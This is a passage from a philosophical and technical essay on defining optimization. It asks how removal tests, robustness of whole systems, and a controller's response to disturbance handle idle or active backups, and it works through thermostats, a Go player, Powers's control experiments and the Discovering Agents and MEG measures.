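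*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* argues that we can't leave the intervener out without a reason. Suppose an intervener stands ready to help an agent do something they couldn't do alone. This helper seems relevant to what the agent is capable of, even while idle. If idle helpers count, the paper argues, we have no principled reason to ignore idle obstructors like Black.

Suppose the player in the Go room wears an earpiece that would suggest a move if they ever got stuck. Someone might fairly say that the player with the earpiece can beat stronger opponents, even in a game where it stays silent. This describes a larger system, the player plus the earpiece. The player plus Shin is also a larger system, and much stronger than the player alone. The two cases look less inconsistent once we say which system we mean, although the objection shows that a verdict about guidance depends on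 where we draw the system's boundary.

### Is the idle backup optimizing?

If the player is optimizing and Shin isn't needed, what is Shin doing? The philosopher Philip Pettit describes factors that never act but still secure a result. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) asks how economists can explain ordinary behaviour by self-interest when people mostly act from habit, friendship or a sense of what is proper. He answers that self-interest can be a "standby" cause. People follow custom without thinking about their own advantage, but if custom goes too far against their interests, they notice and begin to calculate.

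Pettit's model for this is a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. So the posts don't explain why the ball started rolling straight or continues to, but they do explain why it would keep to roughly the same line if something knocked it. Pettit calls this the *resilience* of the pattern. He reads David Lewis's work on conventions in the same way. Drivers keep to the right out of habit, and if the habit stopped serving them, conscious reasoning would take over. In a handout on democracy, Pettit (2024) applies the idea to politics, where citizens may control the conduct of government "on an active or standby basis".

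It can be hard to tell whether a factor is idle. Pettit suggests that economic interest may have been a standby cause of American slave-holding, which would explain why the institution withstood criticism even if slave-holders spoke of religious duty. But people bought and sold slaves as labour in a market, so self-interest was probably active the whole time.

In the earlier example, two thermostats each work in 90% of winters, and removing either one makes a cold winter more likely by the same amount. If the second is a standby backup, the first heats the room in 90 winters out of 100 and the backup in 9, so the first does ten times as much heating. Yet they score equally on a removal test over many winters, because that test measures how much each one adds to the room's resilience.

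In a winter when the first thermostat works, the backup has no effect on the temperature, so it can't be what brings the room to its target. Whether it is optimizing in some other sense depends on what it does while the first one works. A backup that is switched off until it receives a failure signal isn't using the room's temperature at all. Shin reads the board and judges each move, so he may be searching as hard as the player, but his search has no effect on the game.

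The hardest case is a backup thermostat set to 19 degrees in a room that the first thermostat holds at 20. The backup reads the temperature all winter but never turns on its heater, because the room stays above 19. An ordinary thermostat also leaves its heater off on a mild afternoon, and most people would say it is still controlling the room. It seems best to call the backup a working controller that has not yet contributed to the room's temperature. This description allows for Pettit's standby control without crediting the backup with heat from another source.

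### Some difference always remains

Defenders of the removal test can deny that the backup reproduces the same result. Shin would have put the stones in different places, and somebody else would have won the game. Defenders of the principle that Frankfurt attacked make a similar move, which philosophers call the *flicker of freedom*. In a version set in a polling booth, Black will make Jones vote Republican if he doesn't do so on his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margery Naylor replies that Jones still had a small alternative, because he could have refrained from voting Republican *on his own*.

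Fischer answers that this alternative isn't robust enough to matter. If Black steps in, Jones doesn't do anything different but becomes a puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for what he actually did. Some defenders reply that the flicker needn't be an action, because it matters as a sign that nothing determined Jones's choice. Others count Jones's failure to make that particular choice as a way of doing otherwise.

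The Go player has a better flicker of freedom than Jones, because they could have played other moves, good or bad, and Shin would have left many of them alone. But under the definition, what matters is how well the *goal* is met, and if the goal is that the side wins, a win with different stones is worth the same. Describing events finely therefore helps even less here than in the theory of causation, where Lewis complained that it let in too many causes. Optimization also requires the details to make the outcome better or worse, so the player still gets no credit if all wins rank equally.

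To give the player credit, the test's defender has to change the goal to "the side wins by this player's moves". Nobody else can achieve that, so the player passes the test. But a stone on a beach would pass a similar test, since nothing else can make it true that this very stone lies where it lies. Checking whether the new goal is met also requires finding out who produced the win, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. The defender can save the test this way only by conceding that there is a fact about who produced the win, and that we can't learn it from the win alone.

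Timing is a more defensible difference to count. If the backup thermostat takes 50 steps to start and the owner wants warmth quickly, the first thermostat improves on the backup and deserves credit for those 50 steps. Under the removal test, it still gets no credit for the rest of the winter, even though it does all the heating then.

### Choosing the goal or the circumstances

A commenter on Filan's note questions whether the player's main goal is for their side to win. If it were, playing on instead of letting Shin take over would be a failure of optimization. Perhaps they are optimizing very well for something else, such as winning by themselves or having fun. Since one could describe anything as optimizing for exactly what it does, the commenter suggests allowing only goals that are simple to state.

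That would suit a player who knew about Shin and refused his help. Filan's player doesn't know, and the commenter admits that mistakes are hard to handle. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every kind of evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it often. If we inferred her goals from the results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to average over the worlds she might be in, given her evidence, and in most of those the button creates paintings.

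The same averaging helps the Go player. If one player in a thousand has a champion in reserve and the others have no backup, the average difference is 0.999 × 0.60 − 0.001 × 0.39, or about 0.599, almost the full score. But this method requires choosing the probabilities. If we use one set for every agent, those with different beliefs will look foolish. If we use each agent's own beliefs, we first have to find out what they are, and some agents, such as thermostats, have none.

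Averaging also fails when backups are normal. Some philosophers answer Frankfurt by restricting the principle to ordinary circumstances, in which no neurosurgeon is watching. Others require only a *general* ability to do otherwise, such as a stranded driver's ability to drive with no car nearby, and Black leaves Jones's general abilities intact. Similarly, one could say an optimizer is something that *usually* makes a difference. But backups are much more common than neurosurgeons like Black. If every boiler of a certain kind has two relief valves, each valve's ordinary circumstances include the other one. Even where the restricted test works, it treats making a difference as a common symptom of optimization, which leaves open what optimization is.

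### Impact instead of optimization

The simplest reply is that the removal test measures *impact*, or how much better or worse things go because something is there, and does not define optimization. If so, none of Filan's cases is a counterexample. The cap has a large impact on the water, as does the liver on the bank balance, and the Go player has a negative impact on the side's chances when Shin is the backup.

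This isn't quite right as history, since Filan was criticizing definitions that people had proposed, and counts Yudkowsky's among them. But the position holds up well. It keeps everything that made the test attractive, including an experiment that anyone can run and the right answer for someone selling a robot.

The drawback is that an impact score can no longer show whether something is an optimizer. A thermostat and a bottle cap can both score high, and a controller can score zero even though it produced the whole result. If removing a part changes nothing, we can conclude that the part was unnecessary on that occasion, but to conclude that it wasn't optimizing, we would also need to know how the result came about.

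## Optimization as a property of the whole system

The removal test works poorly for the Go player because it scores one part at a time. Alex Flint's definition applies only to the whole system of player, champion and board, and depends on whether that system tends to end in a win.

Flint calls the set of starting states from which a system reaches its target the *basin of attraction*. The target set has to be much smaller than the basin. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which turns parts of this account into formal definitions, mentions two ways to measure a system's robustness, by how many kinds of disturbance it survives and by how large they can be. A capped bottle of water, which scored 10 bits on the removal test, is not an optimizing system, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle.

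A failed thermostat is a disturbance like any other, so a backup makes the room more robust. Suppose the well-insulated room must be within 0.1 degrees of its set point after 300 steps, and each working thermostat removes 1% of the remaining gap per step. The table gives the largest starting gap, in degrees, from which the room meets this requirement.

| | One thermostat | Two, both running | One, with a standby |
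|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 2.0 | 42 | 2.0 |
| First thermostat fails at the start | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every thermostat fails at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An active backup widens the basin even when nothing fails, while a standby backup improves only the second row. Either way, the room is more of an optimizing system with a backup than without one, even though the backup reduced the first thermostat's score on the removal test to almost nothing.

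The rows are harder to combine into one number, because it is unclear how many degrees of starting gap should count as much as one failed thermostat. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves the measurement of size open because none of the candidates is clearly right. Alex Altair has the same doubt in *Draft*, since different dimensions of a system come in different units, and suggests averaging over a probability distribution of starting states instead. If a room gains 11 bits whenever at least one thermostat works, and each works independently 90% of the time, one thermostat gives an average of 9.9 bits and two give 10.89. The 0.99 bits that the second one adds equal the average loss from removing it, so scoring a backup this way amounts to repeating a removal test over many winters.

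### A ball, a valley and a robot

In one of Flint's examples, gravity acts as a backup. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if someone pushes it away, so the ball and valley already form an optimizing system. The example then adds a robot whose goal is also to have the ball at the bottom.

On a clear slope, the robot makes no difference to where the ball ends up, but if a barrier blocks the slope, the ball reaches the bottom only when the robot lifts it over.

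| | With the robot | Without the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear slope | Ball reaches the bottom | Ball reaches the bottom |
| Barrier on the slope | Ball reaches the bottom | Ball stops at the barrier |

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* therefore counts the valley with a robot as more robust than the valley alone. But the robot's contribution appears only in the second row, so an experimenter has to think of testing with a barrier to detect it. On a clear slope, pushes of any direction or strength would not show that the robot can do anything. A disturbance reveals what one part can do only if the other parts can't handle the disturbance without it.

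The barrier works well as a test because it stops gravity but not the robot. Two identical thermostats are harder to tell apart this way. An open window or a cold night affects both equally, and any weather that defeats one working alone may also defeat the other. To see what the second adds without the first, the experimenter has to interfere with the first directly. Flint's definition allows this because a disturbance can affect any part of the system, including the controller. Most systems are robust to only some of these disturbances. In another of Flint's examples, a program looks for the lowest point of a function by taking small steps downhill. Changing its current guess while it runs probably won't stop it from getting there, but changing almost any other variable probably will. A backup copy of the program would make the system robust to changes in those other variables too.

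Some people think the definition is too broad. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note on how to define optimization, rejects any definition that counts a ball rolling downhill as optimization. Altair's research group Dovetail accepts in *Defining optimization* that the ball counts, and places the interesting cases in a narrower class that it calls agents. Whichever view is right, the removal test gives the robot a score of zero on a clear slope.

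### No optimizer to name

Flint speaks of optimizing *systems* and declines to say which part of a system is the optimizer. He uses a tree to show why that question can be a bad one. A tree grows towards its full form in richer or poorer soil and recovers if someone cuts off a branch, but it has no obvious division into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

The liver shows what goes wrong if we insist on an answer. A person who earns a living may well be part of an optimizing system for their bank balance: if they lose some money, they work and earn it back. Someone who then looks for the part responsible, and tests parts by removing them, will find the liver, because the earning stops without it. On Flint's account the liver belongs to a system that tends towards a healthy bank balance, and there is no further fact to find about whether the liver optimizes for money. (The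 body has many controllers with backups of their own, but this argument doesn't depend on them.)

This also removes the need to work out whether the Go player optimizes for losing. The player and Shin Jinseo together win from more starting conditions than the player alone, including those in which the player dies halfway through the game.

The drawback is that people often need to know about the parts. If the owner of the room with two active thermostats finds that it now recovers from a gap of 2 degrees but no longer from one of 42, they can infer that one thermostat has failed, but not which one to repair. If they want the room to stay cold while they are away, they need to know that there are two devices to unplug. And if they want to know which thermostat kept the room warm over the winter, it doesn't help much to know that the room as a whole was robust.

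A commenter under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives a more extreme example, in which gravity pulls two planets towards each other 20 light-years from Earth while people on Earth go about their business. The universe as a whole is then an optimizing system for the collision, since the planets will collide under a wide range of conditions, whatever anyone on Earth does. It would be strange to count people on Earth as part of that optimization, but the definition excludes them only if we draw a smaller boundary around the system. The commenter suggests that some notion of independence between optimizing systems is missing.

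### Adding a part instead of removing it

One proposal for assessing a part of the system is that an object solves a task if adding it turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. A thermostat passes this test in a bare room that would otherwise stay cold, but a brick doesn't.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested the idea in a comment on Flint's essay. In Shah's own version, a computer program is a goal-directed AI system if adding it to *some* environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for some interesting target.

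The words "there is some environment" matter a great deal for backups. Without them, we would test the object in its actual environment, and that test fails whenever the environment is already an optimizing system. Adding the robot to the clear valley, for example, can't turn the valley into an optimizing system because it already is one. With two identical thermostats, the result depends on the order in which the owner bought them. The first turned a bare room into an optimizing system and the second did not, though both now do the same work.

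Shah's version gets this case right because the second thermostat would pass in a bare room, and such a room exists or could exist. But the test measures what a device is able to do. A spare thermostat still in its box also passes, since it would work in a bare room too, so the test can't show which device is heating the room tonight.

The test also needs some limit on what the environment may already contain. If a room's thermostat lacks only a battery, adding the battery turns the room into an optimizing system, but nobody would call the battery a controller. Restricting the test to programs excludes batteries, but a one-line program that starts somebody else's control software would still pass.

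*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes "adding" precise in a way that suggests a repair. The Game of Life's grid of cells has no built-in border between an agent and its surroundings. The post therefore treats both as patterns of cells, and defines an operation that cuts a hole in a surrounding pattern $c$ (the *context*) and puts the pattern $p$ in it. Write the result as $c(p)$. Then $p$ is robust for a target $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if

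$$\text{for every } c \in C, \text{ the run that starts from } c(p) \text{ reaches } P.$$

The largest such $C$ is the basin of attraction for $p$ and $P$. For example, an *eater* is a pattern that destroys small travelling patterns called gliders when they hit it, then returns to its own shape. Its basin includes boards with gliders heading towards it and nothing else around.

Let $P$ be a warm room, and consider two contexts, one with a working backup and one with a broken backup. With the thermostat in the hole, the room gets warm in both. With nothing in the hole, it gets warm only in the first. We can therefore ask how much adding an object enlarges the basin, instead of requiring that it create an optimizing system. The thermostat then gets credit for the second context, and the robot gets credit for the contexts with barriers. But all of this credit comes from contexts in which the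 other means has failed, so someone has to include those contexts and decide how much they count. The definition also has a problem that its authors found after publishing the post. Any finite pattern is robust to clumps of cells that die out by themselves, so if robustness in those contexts were enough, every finite pattern would be an optimizing system.

### Searching for the controllers

Altair's method locates an optimizer by changing part of the system and rerunning it, and needs no candidate in advance. *Draft* describes such an experiment on a glider gun, a Game of Life pattern that keeps producing gliders. For every cell on the board, the experimenter flips that cell, runs the board for 1,000 generations and counts the gliders. Altair expects most flips either to have no effect or to reduce the glider count to about zero.

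If the board has two guns, far apart, and the score is the number of gliders, a flip that wrecks one gun halves the score, so the method finds both guns. If the target is only that some gliders appear, the method finds neither, because at least one gun still works after any single flip.

Dovetail's page *Optimizer* describes the same test, but concedes that one could construct systems where the optimization survives a change to any one part and stops after a change to any larger collection of parts. A room with two thermostats is already an example if we count only the thermostats as parts.

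The obvious remedy is to change two regions at a time. Suppose a building has 1,000 sites where a controller might be, and two of them hold duplicates. Testing every site takes 1,000 runs and finds nothing. Testing every pair takes

$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500 \text{ runs}.$$

At one minute per run, testing the single sites would take about 17 hours and the pairs 347 days. If there are three copies, testing pairs also reveals nothing, and testing the 166,167,000 triples would take 316 years.

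Altair suggests that some kind of binary search might work. The simplest kind, disabling one half of the building and then the other, fails about half the time, because the building stays warm in both runs if the duplicates are in different halves. A more reliable method is to find the smallest $k$ for which disabling sites 1 to $k$ makes the building go cold. Halving the range each time, this takes about ten runs. Site $k$ must hold one of the controllers, since the building stays warm until that site is also disabled. Repeating the search with site $k$ kept disabled finds the other controller. Both searches together take about 20 runs instead of 499,500, and a third copy would add only ten more.

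Mathematicians have studied this as the problem of finding a hidden edge in a graph, where a test on a group of points reveals only whether the group contains both ends of an edge. Kupfer and Nisan (2022), in *Finding a Hidden Edge*, give a method for planning every test before seeing any results. It needs $4\log_2 n$ tests, or 40 for 1,000 sites, if there is exactly one pair to find. Without that guarantee, a plan that uses no randomness and always succeeds needs 499,500 tests, one for each pair of sites. An experimenter who can choose each test based on earlier results needs far fewer. *Non-adaptive Group Testing on Graphs* (2015) cites a result by Angluin and Chen that $12m\log n$ tests are enough to find all of $m$ hidden pairs, which is about 600 tests for five pairs among 1,000 sites.

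So the number of runs isn't the main obstacle. The trouble is that group tests require disabling hundreds of sites at once, and in a real system this breaks other things. To keep accidental damage rare, Altair recommends changing one cell at a time. Unfortunately, that is exactly the kind of test that misses duplicates. If each disabled site has a 0.1% chance of wrecking the run by accident, a test that disables 500 sites gives a false alarm 39% of the time. Disabling only two sites gives one 0.2% of the time, but over 499,500 pairs this still means about 1,000 false alarms for one real pair. (Repeating the runs would expose most of them, at a price.)

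The method can also pick out the wrong part when no accident is involved. Suppose both thermostats get their power through the same fuse. Removing either thermostat alone changes nothing, but removing the fuse leaves the room cold, so the method identifies the fuse as the optimizer.

People who study the inside of language models face the practical problem of finding duplicates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three of the model's attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) help it continue with "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of only about 11%, because eight other heads take over.

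Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component by any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model. They instead remove the primary heads first, then check which remaining heads matter more than before. This takes a number of runs proportional to the number of candidates and requires no search through pairs. Given a random one of the eight backups and a random other head, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

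But this method requires knowing the primary heads in advance. In GPT-2-small, earlier research had already identified the right three. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than a coin toss. In the building with 1,000 sites, finding the first controller is as hard as finding the second.

A small loss after a removal doesn't prove that there is a backup, either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the apparent self-repair in the same model comes from heads that were already pushing against the right answer and push less once the heads they oppose are gone. Similarly, if a heater and an air conditioner are both running in a room, removing the heater cools the room less than one might expect because the air conditioner then runs less, even though nothing has taken over the heating.

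### Assuming the boundary

Dovetail's more recent work mostly sets aside the problem of finding the optimizer. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) starts from a system already split into an environment and a *policy*, which receives observations and chooses actions. The question is then whether a policy that performs well in many environments must contain something like a model of the world and a way of planning. Altair describes agent-like behaviour as moving a system away from its default course, so a controller with a perfect backup would still not show any. The choice of environments matters for the same reason the barrier did. If the environments are all rooms with working backups, a policy of leaving the heater off performs perfectly.

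Winter Cross, a Dovetail research fellow, proved a first result of this kind in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. Cross considers policies that run on a machine with a finite number of internal states, and calls a policy more robust if its total number of successes grows faster as the environment gets larger. A policy that consists of a finite table of responses, with one default action for everything else, eventually reaches situations the table doesn't cover. From then on it can do no better than its default action. So any policy whose successes grow faster than those of every constant action must have more structure than a table, and Cross shows that its diagram of states contains at least two separate loops that lead to different actions.

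If every room has a perfect backup, the constant action "heater off" succeeds in all of them. No policy can succeed in more rooms, so the theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat, even though its internal structure is the same as it would be in a room without a backup.

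## Optimization as a controller's response to disturbance

A thermostat with a perfect backup still turns its heater up when the room cools and down when it warms. One can see this without removing anything, by disturbing the temperature and watching each heater. On this view, what makes something a controller is how it responds to a disturbance, whatever would have happened without it. (Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control works in a similar way.)

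### Pushing on the quantity

William Powers, who wanted psychologists to study people as control systems, tried this on human subjects in the 1970s. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, sat practised subjects in front of a screen with a handle that moved a bar of light, the cursor, up and down. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance, so that

$$\text{cursor} = \text{handle} + \text{disturbance}.$$

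The subjects could see the cursor but not the disturbance. When Powers asked them to hold the cursor still, they typically kept it within about 2% of the full scale, which required moving the handle in a near-perfect mirror image of the disturbance.

In another experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others, and the subject picked one to hold steady. To find out which, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle and the disturbances moved independently, and compared this with its actual variation. Over long runs, three of the cursors varied about as much as expected, and the chosen one varied far less. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, as a check, destroyed the subject's control over it, while covering the others had no effect.

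A removal test would not have picked out the right cursor, because all four would have moved differently if the subject had let go of the handle. Filan's liver example has the same problem. Disturbing the quantity is a better test, because the liver does nothing to replace money taken out of its owner's account.

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, illustrates the full procedure with an imaginary statue. The experimenter predicts how far a push should tilt the statue, pushes it, and finds that it hardly moves because motors in the base tilt it the other way. The experimenter then tries to find and block the sensor that detects the push. Covering a nearby photocell only turns on the floodlights. The sensors turn out to be strain gauges in the base, and once the experimenter disconnects them, a push tilts the statue. A groundskeeper then comes out of the bushes to arrest the experimenter.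 The groundskeeper, who may be another control system, is in effect a standby backup.

Blocking the sensor is a small removal test, so an active backup can make it misleading. Powers's rule is that if control survives when a sensor is blocked, it was the wrong sensor. Suppose a room has two active thermostats and an experimenter covers the first one's sensor. The second thermostat keeps the room warm, so the experimenter would wrongly rule out the first sensor. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by watching the first heater instead of the room. With its sensor covered, that heater stops responding to changes in temperature, no matter what the second one does.

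Watching the heaters also shows how much each thermostat contributes. Suppose a draught cools the room to 1 degree below its set point, and each thermostat supplies 1% of the remaining gap at each step. A lone thermostat eventually supplies the whole degree. Two active thermostats acting on the same reading supply half a degree each. If the second is an idle standby, the first supplies the whole degree and the standby supplies nothing. These contributions always add up to the full correction, whereas the effects of removing each thermostat alone added up to almost nothing. An active backup lowers the first thermostat's contribution only because it supplies half the correction itself.

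### Why watching is often not enough

Good control hides the connection between an action and its result, so data collected without disturbing a system can mislead, even though they are easier to collect. In Powers's experiments, the handle's correlation with the controlled cursor was normally below 0.1, while its correlation with the invisible disturbance was normally above 0.99. A researcher looking for whatever guided the subject's hand would probably reject the cursor as irrelevant, although the disturbance could affect the subject only through the cursor.

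Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had learned to offset changes in how fast money changed hands. While that speed rose between 1988 and 1997, the bank held the growth of the money supply to 3.2% a year, and when the speed fell, it let the money supply grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. Someone looking only at money and inflation might conclude that the money supply has little effect on prices.

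That lesson about statistics comes from the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, not from Friedman's article. The blog told a story, quoted by The American Prospect, about a passenger who doesn't know what a car's gas pedal does. The driver presses the pedal harder going uphill and eases off going downhill. If the driver does this perfectly, the speed never changes, and the passenger sees no connection between the speed and either the pedal or the hills.

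Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, put numbers on this with a simulated controller, which kept changing its output for as long as there was any error. These are the correlations over 1,000 seconds:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

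In this simulation, any correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Variables with a direct causal link therefore show no detectable correlation, while variables without one are almost perfectly correlated. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume *faithfulness*, roughly the principle that causation produces correlation. Defenders of this assumption argue that two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance. But a controller is designed to cancel disturbances, so in a control system the cancellation is expected. Kennaway found that the pattern survives changes to the system's parameters, and collecting more data doesn't remove it.

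A controller's effect is easier to estimate when its control is imperfect. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a teaching exercise, describes someone who sets the heating or cooling each morning according to the temperature outside. If they are a little careless, a standard regression of the indoor temperature on both the weather and the setting estimates both effects correctly, because their mistakes change the setting when the weather hasn't changed. Without those mistakes, the setting and the weather would always move together, and the regression couldn't separate their effects.

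*Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, even claims that one can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. But the disturbance needn't be deliberate. Kennaway's correlation of −0.999 between disturbance and output would reveal the controller to anyone who had measured both.

### Replaying the old output

J Bostock proposed a measure that turns a controller's response into a number. It needs three runs of the same room:

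1. Run the room normally and record what the thermostat does.
2. Run it again with a small nudge to the starting temperature, and let the thermostat respond.
3. Apply the same nudge, but replay the thermostat's output from the first run, so that it acts as if nothing had happened.

At the end, compare how far the second and third runs are from the first:

$$\text{score} = -\ln\frac{\text{remaining deviation when the thermostat responds}}{\text{remaining deviation when its old output is replayed}}$$

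In the well-insulated room, a nudge of 0.001 degrees shrinks by 1% per step if the thermostat responds and stays at 0.001 if it doesn't. Over 1,000 steps the score is $-\ln(0.99^{1000})$, or 10.05. (This ignores the sensor delay in Bostock's example.) A thermostat that removes 2% per step scores about twice as much. A larger nudge doesn't change the score. Large swings in the weather don't change it either, because the swings are the same in all three runs and cancel out.

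With two active thermostats acting on the same reading, the deviation shrinks by 2% per step when both respond. If the experimenter replays the first one's output, the second still removes 1% per step. The first therefore scores

$$-\ln\frac{0.98^{1000}}{0.99^{1000}} = 20.20 - 10.05 = 10.15.$$

| What the experimenter replays | Score over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| A thermostat with no backup | 10.05 |
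| Either of two active thermostats | 10.15 |
| Both active thermostats together | 20.20 |
| The first thermostat, with an idle standby | 10.05 |
| The idle standby | 0 |

So a backup that works all the time doesn't reduce the first thermostat's score at all. This is due to the logarithm, not the replay. We could also score an ordinary removal by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the final gaps with and without the thermostat, and the unrounded gaps would again give 10.15. In degrees, though, removing either thermostat alone still changes the final temperature very little.

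The replay matters more in the standby room. Removing the first thermostat starts the standby, which does the same job, so the removal test gives zero even with a logarithm. Replaying the first thermostat's output keeps its heater running, so the standby doesn't start and nothing corrects the nudge. The replay test therefore gives the first thermostat its full 10.05.

This depends on what would start the standby thermostat. If it monitors results, as Shin Jinseo does when he watches how well the game is going, it might detect the drift in room temperature and step in during the replay. If it removed the deviation as quickly as the first thermostat would have, the first thermostat's score would fall to about zero. A small enough nudge avoids this problem because the standby wouldn't react to it.

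Small nudges also cause a problem for the backup thermostat, which is set to 19 degrees in a room held at 20. It doesn't react to a nudge of 0.001 degrees, so it scores zero. If a draught instead cools the room to 15 degrees, and the backup removes 1% of the gap below 19 at each step, it runs for 109 steps and scores about 0.52. The score of any controller with a threshold therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. That seems right for this backup, which protects the room against serious cold but does nothing about small fluctuations.

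### Changing what an action does

Powers and Bostock disturb the temperature, but one can also disturb the controller's influence over it, for example by rewiring the heater. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their *policy* (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

The definition is meant to separate purpose from luck. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

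Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse can't see it. The chance of getting it by trying to go right is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 for trying to go left. Now the experimenter changes the rule so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start going left. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. A single surprise would test only how the existing policy copes.

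As a further check on whether the mouse is adapting to get cheese, the experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

A backup weakens the mouse's reason to adapt. Suppose someone brings it cheese with probability $r$ whenever it ends up in the wrong square. Its chance of getting cheese is $0.70 + 0.30r$ if it tries to go right and $0.30 + 0.70r$ if it tries to go left, a difference of $0.40(1-r)$. When $r$ is 0.999, trying to go right fails 3 times in 10,000 and trying to go left fails 7 times. An ideal reasoner would still prefer to go right, but a real mouse would need thousands of trials to notice any difference.

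When $r$ is 1, the mouse gets cheese whatever it does, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch between equally good policies without a reason. Under that assumption, the mouse behaves as before and fails the test, as the rock does.

The full procedure can still identify the mouse as an agent, because it tests each part of the system under every possible setting of the others. If experimenters can change the rule for delivering cheese, some tests will turn off the deliveries, and the mouse will adapt. A perfect backup therefore prevents experimenters from detecting an agent only if they can't interfere with the backup.

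### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, later developed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) with two others. MEG measures how well the assumption that a system pursues a goal predicts what it does, and it is the measure that scored a mouse at 0.69 or 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for the test in *Discovering Agents* because that test gives only a yes or a no, and the answer can depend on which variables the experimenter labels as the rules of the system.

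The calculation starts with a goal, such as getting cheese. For each level of success that is possible, one finds the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of skill. One then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's real choices, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single choice among $n$ options,

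$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi'(\text{choice} \mid \text{situation}) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, and $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies. For a single choice, these policies give each option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected reward}}$, where $\beta$ describes how strongly the mouse favours better options. When $\beta$ is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is infinite, it always picks the best option.

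In this version there is no ice and the mouse can see where the cheese is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it goes the right way 80% of the time, the policy that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

If the mouse always goes the right way, the best policy predicts it perfectly, the first two terms become zero and the score is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

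MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. Every policy then achieves the same result, including choosing actions purely at random, so assuming the system has that goal predicts its behavior no better than guessing.

None of the paper's examples includes a backup, but one can work out from its definition why a nearly perfect backup leaves the score alone and a perfect one reduces it to zero. Suppose again that someone brings the cheese with probability $r$ whenever the mouse goes the wrong way. Going the wrong way now has an expected reward of $r \times 1 + (1-r) \times (-1) = 2r - 1$, so the right choice is better by $2(1-r)$. To predict a mouse that is right 80% of the time, we need

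$$e^{2\beta(1-r)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 2}{1-r}.$$

For every $r$ below 1, some value of $\beta$ gives the same predictions as before, and the score stays the same. When $r$ is exactly 1, the two choices have equal rewards, so no value of $\beta$ makes one more likely than the other. The last column of the table shows how much more likely this mouse is to get cheese than one that chooses at random.

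| Chance $r$ that the backup delivers | Best-fitting $\beta$ | MEG | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | any | 0 | 0 |

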